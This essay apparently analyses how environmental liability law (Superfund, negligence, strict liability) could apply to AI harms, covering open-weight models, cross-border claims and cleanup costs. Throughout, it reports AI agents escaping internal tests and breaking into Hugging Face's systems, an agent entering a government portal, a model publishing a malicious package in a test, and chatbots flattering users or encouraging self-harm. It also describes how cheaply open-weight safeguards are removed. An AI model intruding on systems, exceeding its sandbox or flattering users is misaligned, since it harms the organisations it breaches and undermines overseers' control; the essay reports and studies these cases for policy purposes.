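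Suppose a developer can test a dangerous model up to five times a month. The first test is worth $50,000 to the developer, and the others are worth $40,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000. Each test causes $25,000 of expected harm to outsiders even if the developer takes reasonable care. Under strict liability, it runs three tests. Under negligence, it runs all five because it pays for none of the harm, and the last two together cost society $20,000 more than they are worth.

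Now suppose each test also produces safety knowledge worth $20,000 to other companies. All five tests are then worth running, but strict liability prevents the last two, which costs society $20,000. The arguments about benefits and activity levels therefore both depend on whether the harm that remains after reasonable care is greater than the benefit that nobody pays for.

Negligence also does too little to discourage dangerous ways of doing the same thing, such as driving an SUV instead of a small car, according to *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. It even fails to encourage some precautions. Shavell describes a construction firm that keeps an old crane because it expects nobody could easily prove it needed a new one. Weil sees the same problem with AI safeguards that are not yet established practice.

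Weil thinks the gap matters most when models behave unpredictably. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that current science can't predict or prevent the behaviour behind some failures. If no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm, a court can't fault the developer for failing to take one, so the victim loses.

Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case of *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Courts don't find a careful driver negligent for taking a longer route for the view,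 because social norms allow it, but Ramakrishnan sees no similar norm for releasing a dangerous AI system. He adds that a developer would risk punitive damages if it told a jury that it could not have prevented its model's behaviour, and he found no AI developer that had tried this defence.

This answer works well when a developer releases a model that is clearly too dangerous, but less well for small risks that a developer takes many times. In *Bolton*, a cricket ball hit a woman standing outside the ground, and she lost her case because balls so rarely went that far. Once a court considers an activity reasonable, nobody is liable in negligence for the harm that remains. A developer whose tests each carried a small chance of an escape could be in the same position as the cricket club, in which case liability law would give it no reason to run three tests instead of five.

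### Harms where little benefit is at stake

The benefit argument is strongest for services that help many people who don't pay, such as free medical information or open-weight models that defenders can run themselves. It is much weaker for plain malfunctions, such as a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully drafted strict liability rule for such malfunctions would largely avoid his objection, since the malfunction itself suggests carelessness. Some useful services would still be at risk, because a developer that could not reliably prevent the malfunction might stop its chatbot from discussing mental health at all.

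The argument is weakest for agents that escape from internal tests. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't improve the agents' test scores, and it gave outsiders nothing of value. As Ramakrishnan notes, developers use their models internally mainly to speed up their own research, so they keep much of the immediate gain. Making them pay for escapes would give them no reason to have their public chatbots refuse more questions. They could reduce what they owed by isolating tests better, monitoring them more closely or running fewer risky ones. Hylton's point about shared risk also favours strict liability here, since Hugging Face exposed OpenAI to no comparable danger.

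Fewer tests could still deprive other developers and the public of knowledge they need about dangerous models. But subsidizing safety tests is more practical than subsidizing a chatbot's answers, because a government could pay a developer for completing a test and publishing the results without having to value millions of conversations. Weil recommends prizes and other public money for safety research, because companies are likely to spend too little on it even if they expect to pay for the harm their systems cause.

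## What changes when the source can be copied and the harm has no site?

OpenAI could deactivate the research model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 because the company had never given the weights to anyone else. If it had published them, any copies other people had downloaded would have kept working. Polluters rarely have this problem because pollutants such as solvents can't be copied.

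### Three properties of a contaminated site

Three facts about the waste at Bluff Road made it easier to estimate the cost of the problem and make someone pay it. The amount of waste was finite, so each drum the contractor removed left one fewer to deal with. Leaked chemicals either stayed near the drums or became diluted as they spread. The site was four acres in South Carolina, where courts could order the landowners to pay.

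Plenty of pollution lacks at least one of these properties. Scientists find some PFAS in rain far from any factory, though in tiny amounts. For most of the twentieth century, a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, discharged slag into the Columbia River, which carried it into Washington State. In *Pakootas v. Teck Cominco* (2006), the Ninth Circuit let a Superfund claim go ahead against the smelter's Canadian owner because the slag was leaching metals on the American side, and the court could still treat that stretch of river as the site. The owner eventually had to pay a group of Native American tribes more than $8 million for their investigation and legal costs.

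Published model weights lack all three properties. Dividing a tonne of solvent among ten sites leaves 100 kilograms at each, whereas copying a model to ten computers puts the whole model on each and costs almost nothing. The table compares the drums with three ways of holding a model.

| | Is the quantity finite? | Does it stay put or weaken? | Is it in one jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drums at Bluff Road | Yes | Yes | Yes |
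| Published weights | No, anyone can make another copy | No, each copy is as capable as the first | No |
| Stolen weights | Only if the thief makes no more copies | It may stay with the thief, at full strength | Often nobody knows |
| Hosted model | Yes in practice, because the provider controls every copy | It stays on the provider's servers | The provider is easy to find, but users may be anywhere |

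This contrast is slightly overstated, because a copy is useful only to someone who can run it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. This offers limited protection, since one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. An old copy may also become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can exploit, even though the copy itself has not changed.

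Stolen weights are harder to classify. A warehouse manager will probably notice missing drums, but a developer whose weights have been stolen still has its own copy and may notice nothing. But a thief who wants an advantage over rivals has a reason not to share the model. Ramakrishnan argues that product liability would not cover the theft, because the developer has not sold or distributed anything, but that negligence law could. He cites a 2008 decision in which Florida's supreme court held that an organisation holding anthrax owed a duty of care to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Anthrax, like a model, can multiply after it leaves the laboratory. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that gives its weights to an outside tester without checking the tester's security.

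Of the three, a hosted model is most like an ordinary industrial plant. The provider may run thousands of copies at once, but it can switch them all off, including versions that customers have adapted through its interface. Others can still copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models and replicate their capabilities. Switching off the original would not stop a model trained that way.

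### What a developer loses by publishing weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights loses the monitoring that a closed model allows. Tse and colleagues include staff of Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, so some of the losses they list from open release are their own company's. They suggest indirect substitutes, such as watching for abuse of similar hosted models and examining modified versions that people post publicly, but accept that these do not fully replace the lost monitoring.

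A developer that releases a model's weights loses the ability to correct mistakes in copies others have already downloaded. If a provider discovers that its hosted chatbot encourages self-harm, it can change the model for everyone that day. If the same flaw turns up in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it. By then, companies may have built the flawed model into hundreds of products, and they would have to replace it in each one.

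A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month. It could not have withdrawn that model for any reason.

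The only remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the weights, and research from 2025 and 2026 on how long they last is mostly discouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Casper and colleagues found that tamper-resistance methods often looked far more durable in their inventors' tests than in other people's. Thousands of open-weight models whose makers deliberately disabled the safeguards are already in circulation. Further training for an innocent purpose can also weaken safeguards by accident.

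Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this method as more robust against misuse but still calls protections for open-weight models immature. Casper and colleagues report good results for whole fields such as dangerous biology, though one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. The method is harder to apply to hacking, since defenders need the same knowledge. A model can also still use dangerous information that a user supplies.

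A developer of open-weight models takes most of its important precautions before release. Negligence law can deal with that, because a court could ask whether the developer tested what the model would do without its safeguards, given that somebody was likely to remove them. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

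A developer can also postpone publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then offered it more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, prefer the term "open spectrum AI" to "open source AI" because systems can be open to different degrees. A liability rule could reflect this by treating a hosted trial as still under the developer's control and the later publication as a separate decision.

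### Pollutants that multiply

Some sources of environmental harm also copy themselves. In the late 1860s, around the time of *Rylands*, the amateur entomologist Étienne Trouvelot brought European spongy moths to Medford, Massachusetts, to breed them for silk. Some escaped. By the time the caterpillars began stripping the town's trees, Trouvelot had gone back to France. The state spent over a million dollars in the 1890s trying to eradicate the moths, and failed. By then it was little use knowing who was responsible or where the moths had started.

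Nobody knows who introduced most invasive species. Zebra mussels, which clog water pipes, probably reached the Great Lakes in the 1980s in a ship's ballast water, but no one has identified the ship. Congress responded with rules on how all ships must handle their ballast water. Under a 2014 European Union regulation, member states must aim to recover the costs of invasive species from polluters, but they can do this only when they can find the polluter.

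Genetically modified crops are a more encouraging comparison. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a maize made by Aventis CropScience, for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food, out of concern that it might cause allergies. Farmers planted it on less than 1 percent of America's maize acreage, but in September 2000 campaigners found it in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, export buyers became wary, and maize growers who had never planted StarLink sued.

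Much of the mixing had happened on farms and in grain stores that Aventis didn't run. But StarLink contained a protein that a simple test could detect, and Aventis held the permit for StarLink, so the growers could name a defendant without finding out which truck or field had contaminated their grain. In 2002 a federal court in Illinois let growers sue over maize that StarLink had physically contaminated, but largely refused claims based only on a fall in the market price. Aventis and a seed company settled with the growers for $110 million in 2003.

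The rice case was bigger. In August 2006 the US government announced that LibertyLink rice, an unapproved experimental variety, had been found in the country's long-grain supply. Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice, the European Union demanded tests, and prices fell. Government investigators spent over a year without establishing how the modified rice had got into commercial seed. The growers still won, because everyone knew whose rice it was. Bayer had acquired it when it bought Aventis's crop business in 2002. Juries found Bayer negligent in a series of test trials, and in 2011 it agreed to pay up to $750 million to about 11,000 growers, an average of roughly $68,000 each.

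Something that copies itself can be easier to trace than a solvent because each copy carries the same label. Model weights can also carry a label, and Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from the weights alone. But these methods require access to the weights. Investigators could take a sample from any grain store, whereas a criminal can keep a modified model on a private computer, leaving investigators only its behavior to examine.

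The losses also had a natural limit that AI lacks. American farmers generally buy new maize seed every year, so StarLink largely stopped multiplying once the seed companies had cleared it from their stocks. By 2008 regulators considered it almost gone from the food supply and stopped recommending tests. Arkansas banned planting one affected rice variety and required seed tests. Both efforts relied on a fairly small number of seed suppliers and on farmers who wanted the problem to end. The main websites for sharing models could similarly limit new downloads, but people who already have a copy don't need to download it again.

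The growers' cases were also easier because the defendants had American operations that an American court could reach. The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, a treaty adopted in 2010 and in force since 2018, deals with modified organisms that cross borders. It requires each country to make an "operator" respond to significant damage to biodiversity, or to a sufficient likelihood of it. The operator is anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism, and each country decides whether that means the developer, the permit holder, the exporter, the importer, the carrier or someone else. If the operator does nothing, the authorities can act and recover their costs. Countries may cap what an operator owes and set time limits for claims.

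This design suits copied models in one way, since a country can choose an importer within its reach instead of a developer abroad. But a claimant must still establish a causal link, the design leaves growers' lost sales mostly to national law, and the United States is not a party. The definition of an operator would also need to change for AI, because the developer of an open-weight model controls only its own copy after release.

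### When the source is abroad

It is now ordinary for companies to use AI from abroad. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen worry mainly about security and dependence on China, and they want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But some of their findings matter just as much to anyone who might have to sue.

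Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) also reports that neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Contracts and shipments connected the chemical companies to the Bluff Road site, but when an engineer downloads a model file, there may be no contract, payment or customer record to connect the developer to the harm.

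Suppose a flaw in one of these models exposed guests' home addresses to a burglar. A guest suing the Chinese developer in an American court would face three difficulties. First, American law would have to apply, which is the easiest part if the harm happened in the United States, as *Pakootas* suggests. Second, the court would need power over the developer, which usually requires the developer to have directed some business towards the place where the court sits. Third, the guest would have to collect the money, perhaps from a company with no assets in America.

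After Hurricane Katrina, builders in the southern United States used Chinese plasterboard that gave off sulphurous gases and corroded the wiring. Homeowners began suing in 2009. One of the makers, Taishan Gypsum, ignored the first lawsuit and then disputed the court's jurisdiction. An appeals court ruled against Taishan in 2014, and the company agreed to pay $248 million in 2019. American courts can therefore sometimes hold a Chinese manufacturer liable, but this case took ten years, and Taishan had sold its product to American buyers. A developer that only posts a free file online has done less to bring itself under an American court's jurisdiction.

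That could change as Chinese developers look for revenue. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that signs such agreements with American companies would find it harder to argue that it does no business in the United States.

The same committees describe an attack that is even harder to tie to one place. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Press reports said the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks are in South Korea, the tool and the model came from China, and the attacker could be anywhere. Even if a rule made DeepSeek strictly liable, the banks would still need a court that could enforce it.

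American developers cause cross-border harm too. An OpenAI agent, for example, got into an Australian government portal. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that such harms are built into the AI industry because companies train models, adapt them and sell services in different countries. Tran's examples include an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but even this small dispute raised questions about which country's courts should hear it and which country's law they should apply. Countries also differ in how much they compensate victims, how well their courts work and whether local companies can buy insurance.

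Governments on both sides of the Pacific have something to lose, which is one reason for modest optimism. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing open-weight models an area of mutual interest, because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. But agreeing to research safeguards together is much easier than agreeing to enforce each other's damages awards, and Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make a liability treaty hard to negotiate.

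### Who should answer for a modified copy?

Cursor's Composer 2 shows how responsibility for an AI harm can be divided. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), Anysphere reportedly built it on an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. If Composer 2 wrecked a customer's database, the fault might lie in Moonshot's original training, in Anysphere's changes or in the way Anysphere ran the result. Anysphere is an American company that both modified and deployed the model, so an American customer could at least sue a company in the same country. In other cases, the original developer, the modifier and the deployer may be unrelated parties in three different countries.

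The simplest answer would be to choose one company in the chain in advance and direct every claim to it, as nuclear law does with the operator of a power station. Tran doubts that this could work for AI and describes the choice as almost infeasible in practice. A nuclear operator is a large business with a fixed plant, whereas the company that deploys a modified model may be a startup in a poor country. It may also be impossible to tell how much each company in the chain contributed to the harm.

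Suppose a modified model causes a loss of $10 million, and a court assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to the original developer, 30 percent to a small company that modified the model, and 10 percent to a large company that ran it. The developer is abroad and ignores the court, and the modifier has only $500,000. If each owes only its own share, the victim collects $500,000 from the modifier and $1 million from the company that ran the model. Under joint and several liability, the victim collects the full $10 million, but $9.5 million comes from the company that was least responsible. Large companies would have a strong reason to avoid models from developers they couldn't sue. The House chairmen might welcome that, but it would also hurt smaller developers with safe models.

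The case for suing the first developer is strongest when the flaw was in the original. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects the idea that developers should escape liability because they gave the model away. He compares it to charitable immunity, a now discredited rule that protected charities from lawsuits, and argues that donors of software still owe a duty of care. Product liability is less certain to apply. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguably would apply to a developer that published the weights for commercial advantage, but almost certainly wouldn't apply to one with no such motive. A victim might therefore have to prove the developer's motive, which seems a poor basis for deciding who pays.

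Open weights make it easier to tell whether the original developer or a later modifier introduced a harmful behavior. An expert can run the original and modified models on the same requests and compare them, much as the chemists compared tarballs with oil from BP's well. If both behave in the same harmful way, the modifier probably didn't introduce the problem. If only the modified version does, suspicion shifts to the modifier. The comparison won't settle every case, because a model can respond differently to the same request. With a closed model, an outside expert may need the developer's cooperation to make the comparison at all.

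Strict liability for everything strangers do to a published model is open to the same objection as strict liability for a customer's crimes. Even so, California, New York and three other states have tried to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification of their models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* presents such measures as a threat to open development of the most advanced models.

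The modifier is the natural defendant for harm that the modification caused. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then puts it on the market, already counts as its manufacturer. It is hard to decide which modifications are substantial. For the separate duties in the EU's AI Act, the European Commission suggests treating a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. That would be a bad test for liability, because a modification can be dangerous and use far less. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing the safeguards from the newest model from Zhipu (also called Z.AI) at a few thousand dollars of computing, far below a third of what it takes to train a leading model. Courts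 should instead look at how the modification changed the model's behaviour.

The victim will often be able to find only the company that ran the model. Product law has dealt with this problem before. The European directive lets an injured person sue the importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU, and it makes a company that builds free software into a commercial product liable for defects in that software. Texas generally protects shops that only sell a faulty product from liability, but not if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. A similar rule for AI would let Airbnb's guests sue Airbnb over a flaw in Qwen. That seems fair for a large company that chose the model, tested it and saved money by using it. It would be harsher on a village clinic that had done the same with a medical chatbot.

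Websites that only distribute weights are a different matter. Hugging Face stores huge numbers of models for other people, and Casper and colleagues note that such platforms can struggle to find the ones that break their rules. The Bluff Road landlords had to pay even though they had never touched the waste, but they had one tenant on four acres and could have inspected the site. A website could reasonably owe more if it leaves a dangerous copy up after someone has pointed it out.

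## What would it mean to clean up after an AI?

When a website takes down a dangerous model, it stops new downloads, but few people would call that a cleanup. The Superfund law makes companies pay for cleanups, so somebody has to decide when a site is clean enough for the work to stop. An AI version of the law would need a similar stopping point, which is easier to define for some AI harms than for a polluted river. Nobody has a plausible definition for other AI harms.

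### How clean is clean enough?

The main rules are in a regulation called the National Contingency Plan, and eCFR's *Remedial investigation/feasibility study and selection of remedy* contains its section on choosing a remedy. Investigators first establish what is in the soil and water, how people might come into contact with it, and what risk they would face if nobody did anything. Engineers then draw up several possible remedies, always including doing nothing more. The agency in charge, often the EPA, publishes its preferred remedy and gives the public at least 30 days to comment before making a final decision.

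The agency judges the options by nine criteria, which fall into three groups:

- Every remedy must protect health and the environment, and must meet the standards in other relevant environmental laws unless a waiver applies.
- Among the remedies that pass, the agency weighs long-term effectiveness, short-term effects, practicality, cost, and how far treatment reduces the waste's toxicity, mobility or volume.
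- The agency also considers whether the state and the local community accept the plan.

Cost can decide between two remedies that both protect people, but it can't excuse one that doesn't.

For chemicals that cause cancer, an acceptable level generally leaves a person with an extra lifetime cancer risk of between one in 10,000 and one in a million. The agency starts from one in a million when no other standard settles the matter. A site can therefore count as clean and still contain waste. If too much remains for people to use the site without restrictions, the agency must review the remedy at least every five years.

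Government trustees claim damages for harm to natural resources on the public's behalf, separately from cleanup costs. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, they measure these damages by the cost of restoring or replacing the resource, or acquiring an equivalent. A town on a polluted river might recover the cost of a new water system this way, according to an EPA fact sheet, but not the tax revenue it lost.

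### The Hudson River

From about 1947 to 1977, General Electric (GE) discharged PCBs, a group of toxic and very persistent chemicals, into the Hudson River from two factories in New York State. The river became a Superfund site in 1984. At first the EPA left the riverbed sediment alone because it had too little evidence that any cleanup method was reliable. In 2002 it chose dredging, followed by years of monitoring while the river recovered.

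GE dredged the upper Hudson between 2009 and 2015, at a cost of $1.7 billion according to WAMC's *EPA Says PCB Cleanup Is Working, Others Disagree* (2017). The EPA's *Final Third Five-Year Review Report for the Hudson River PCBs Superfund Site* (2025) reports that the dredging removed 76 percent of the PCBs from the upper river, more than the 65 percent the EPA had planned for. But the riverbed also held far more PCBs than the EPA had expected. The EPA had expected to remove 69,800 kilograms, and the dredgers removed 156,000. Where they couldn't remove all the polluted sediment, they covered what remained with caps, which span 107 acres of the riverbed.

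The EPA's long-term goal is 0.05 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram of fish, a level at which an adult could safely eat a half-pound portion every week. Its models had predicted that fish would reach an interim target of 0.4 within five years of the dredging. The average was 0.71 in 2021, six years after the dredging ended, and 0.58 in 2022. If the level then fell by 5 percent a year, it would take about 48 years to reach 0.05.

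The EPA has not decided whether the cleanup protects people, because it wants more years of data on fish. WAMC's *EPA finalizes third five-year review of Hudson River cleanup* (2025) reported that an addendum would follow by 2027 at the latest. The claim for harm to natural resources is further behind. The Hudson River Natural Resource Trustees began their assessment in 1997 and have not finished it. Their *Hudson River Remedial Injury Determination* (2021) added the harm done by the dredging itself. An analysis publicised by Scenic Hudson, an advocacy group, estimated that GE could owe as much as $11.4 billion for natural resources, more than six times the reported cost of the dredging.

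Still, the people who disagree about the Hudson can all look at the amount of PCBs in a kilogram of fish, but most AI harms have no measurement like that.

### Sites that nobody can restore

The National Contingency Plan allows for cleanups that fall short. The agency can waive a standard if meeting it is technically impracticable from an engineering perspective. If it can't restore polluted groundwater, it is expected to stop the pollution from spreading, keep people from drinking the water and look for other ways to reduce the risk. Chang cited estimates from the 1980s that partly cleaning up a groundwater site cost $5 million to $10 million on average, while fully restoring a badly polluted aquifer could take decades and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

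The EPA has contained the pollution at Iron Mountain in California but has not restored the site. Mining there ended in 1963, but air and water still react with the exposed rock to form acid. The EPA's *Sixth Five-Year Review Report for Iron Mountain Mine Superfund Site* (2018) records a pH as low as −3.6, far more acidic than battery acid. According to USGS's *Extreme acid mine drainage at Iron Mountain California* (2018), cleanup measures have cut the copper and zinc leaving the site by 95 percent. But a treatment plant has to keep neutralising the acid that the mine produces.

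PFAS are even harder to clean up. In 2024 the EPA set a goal of zero for two of the best-known PFAS in drinking water, with an enforceable limit of 4 parts per trillion for each, about the lowest level that laboratories could reliably measure. When the goal is zero, the National Contingency Plan sets the enforceable limit as the target for cleaning up drinking-water sources. A carbon filter can bring the water down to that limit, but the PFAS end up in the carbon, which somebody then has to store or burn. And because rain already carries traces of PFAS, nobody can return a site to the way it was before companies started making them.

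At other sites, the main work has not started. Warren (2026), in *Cleanup of NJ's Passaic River inches forward with $125M settlement*, reports that the cleanup of toxic sediment in the lower Passaic has been pending for more than 40 years. The proposed settlement would pay only for the plants that will process the sediment once dredging begins.

Many Superfund sites can only be contained, so it would be unfair to reject the comparison with pollution just because the same is true of an AI harm. It is a more serious problem if nobody can say what containing the harm or restoring what it damaged would involve.

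### What is the baseline for AI?

A cleanup needs a baseline, the condition it is meant to restore or at least approach. The table compares five kinds of AI harm.

| Harm | What someone can contain | What someone can restore | What money can only compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breached computer network | The intruder's access | Software, settings and credentials | Lost business while systems were down |
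| Leaked personal data | Copies on websites that cooperate | Passwords and card numbers, by replacing them | Exposure of facts that nobody can change |
| Published model weights | New downloads from the main websites | Nothing | Losses from later misuse |
| False content in circulation | The original post | Some readers' beliefs | Lasting damage to a reputation |
| A death | The danger to other users | Nothing | The family's loss |

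A breached network has the best baseline, because an owner who kept a clean backup can restore the software exactly, which nobody can do for a riverbed. But it is hard to know which backup is clean. OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts as early as May 2026, so a backup from June could have preserved something the agents left behind. Hugging Face also had to decide how far to go, for example how many credentials to replace as a precaution. The EPA faces the same kind of choice when it decides how far beyond the worst sediment to dredge.

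For leaked data, the baseline is clear, because the owner usually knows who was supposed to have the information. Restoring it is easier for some information than for other information, since a bank can cancel a card number in minutes but a patient can't replace a diagnosis. Even compensation may be hard to get before anyone misuses the data. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not sue for damages in federal court, because the agency had never sent their files to anyone.

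A model can also retain personal data from its training. Machine unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on particular data, without the expense of retraining it from scratch. These methods have worked poorly so far. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested methods designed to keep the rest of the model useful. The models retained an average of 21 percent of the information that was supposed to be removed, and 83 percent after the researchers compressed them, as people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues reversed the effects of leading methods with no more than 16 steps of further training.

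Better methods would still change only the developer's copy, not a copy on someone else's laptop or the leaked file that the data came from.

The baseline for published weights is just as clear, since only the developer had them before publication, but nobody can restore it. The remaining option is to protect the people and systems the model might harm, much as a water company installs filters when nobody can clean the aquifer. For example, if a model is good at exploiting a particular flaw in web servers, server owners can fix the flaw. Until someone misuses the model, it is hard to say what the developer should pay for, and afterwards the dispute is about the misuse.

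For false content, the baseline is what people would have believed without it, which nobody recorded. Corrections help, but psychologists have found that people often keep relying on a false report even after accepting that it was wrong. Correction is also much harder when the audience is large. The woman who says her former boyfriend sent out false clinical-style reports about her can correct them one by one, if she can find out who received them, but nobody can do that for a fake video that millions of strangers have watched and shared.

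Nothing can bring back a person who has died, but a developer can fix the flaw that contributed to the death, which protects other users, and a court can make the developer pay the family. AI law would have trouble borrowing the Superfund law's approach to risk, which would mean defining a chatbot as safe enough when the danger to each user is below one in a million. Toxicologists have data on how cancer rates rise with the dose of a chemical, but nobody has equivalent data for conversations with a chatbot. A chatbot can also expose far more people. A risk of one in a million would probably kill nobody in a town of 10,000 people, but it would kill about 500 of a chatbot's 500 million users.

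### Hugging Face's bill

The Superfund law lets private parties, as well as governments, recover the necessary costs of a cleanup that follows the National Contingency Plan. A similar rule for AI could cover most of Hugging Face's response to the break-in: forensic work, rebuilding machines, replacing credentials, and notifying users and any affected partners or customers. The cost of replacing credentials only as a precaution would be more debatable, but some of it would probably qualify.

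Tracing the source of the harm would probably count as cleanup too. In *Key Tronic Corp. v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court let a company recover what it had paid its lawyers to identify other polluters, but not what it had paid them to sue. Tracing can be expensive after an AI incident. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* warns that establishing what an agent did across several organisations can take substantial forensic reconstruction. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to notify people before it knows who was responsible, so some spending can't wait until the tracing is done.

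Other costs are less like cleanup. Hugging Face tightened its system controls and improved its alarms so that a serious alert would reach somebody within minutes. These changes left it better protected than before the break-in, so a court might reasonably refuse to make OpenAI pay for them. Lost business isn't a response cost either. Ticong, in *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, advises victims to record labour and outside response expenses from the start, and service disruption separately. This is sensible because different rules may apply to each.

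The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the records of what its agents did and to commit $100 million worth of computing power, so that Hugging Face's users could build defences. This is closer to a claim for damage to natural resources than to a cleanup bill, because the computing power would go towards something many people share.

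Copying the Superfund law word for word could also make the victim of a break-in liable. The law treats the current owner of a site as a responsible party, so under an exact copy Hugging Face could have been liable to anyone who paid to clean up its servers. To avoid liability, it might have had to prove that it took due care, which could have been difficult because the intruder got in through flaws in the way it processed datasets. An AI version should exempt owners whose only connection with the incident is that someone broke into their systems.

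### The same bill under negligence

In a negligence case, Hugging Face would first have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. It has good evidence of that, and the next victim of such an incident may have better. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that after July, another company would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences.

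Proving carelessness might not be enough to win compensation. Under the economic-loss rule, courts generally don't award damages in negligence for financial losses that don't result from an injury to the claimant or damage to their property. One reason is that a single accident can cost huge numbers of people money. California's supreme court applied the rule to pollution in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas storage site near Los Angeles had leaked for about four months, thousands of residents had moved out, and local businesses had lost their customers. The court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence.

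Hugging Face would have a better argument than those businesses, because the agents had entered its own machines. But the machines were physically unharmed, and courts disagree about whether corrupted software or data counts as damaged property. If a court decided it didn't, Hugging Face could prove OpenAI was careless and still recover nothing for the cleanup.

Legislatures can override the rule. The Oil Pollution Act lets people claim profits they lost because a spill damaged property or natural resources, even if the property wasn't theirs. Congress has already come close to defining response costs for hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue for their losses, which include the cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data and systems. Victims can qualify by losing at least $5,000 within a year. The AI equivalent of a reportable quantity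 could also be measured in dollars of response cost, which are easier to compare than numbers of computers.

The Act is hard to apply here because it covers people who access a computer intentionally and, as Mishcon de Reya points out, no individual had directed the agents to break in. It also rules out civil claims for negligently designed software. A strict liability rule for AI break-ins could use the Act's list of costs without requiring intent.

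No court has tested any of this for the July break-in. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit law group, not Hugging Face, sued OpenAI in California in September. The group wants a court order against further hacking, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Such an order might prevent another break-in, but it wouldn't pay for the cleanup from July. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

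### What makes a cleanup possible

Cleanup has a clear meaning when somebody knows the state of things before the incident and controls everything that has to change to restore it. The owner of a breached network usually meets both conditions. The victim of a data leak meets only the first, because strangers hold the copies. Nobody meets either condition when a fake has been widely shared.

The same kind of AI incident can fall on either side of this line. When a Claude model published a malicious software package in one of Anthropic's tests, 15 outside systems ran it. Cleaning up after that is a finite job, since each owner can check its own system and replace any credentials the package exposed. If the package had copied itself from those systems to others, nobody would have had a complete list of systems to clean.

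The developer often has the best chance of producing such a list, which is one reason Delangue's request for the agents' records matters. Without those records, Ticong notes, victims may have to replace credentials or rebuild systems before they have a full account of what happened. If an agent compromised 20 of a company's 2,000 servers, a reliable log from the developer would let the company rebuild only those 20. Without the log, the company might have to treat all 2,000 as suspect. A developer that had to pay for the cleanup would have a good reason to share the log quickly.

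## Can liability deter harm that is irreversible or too large to pay for?

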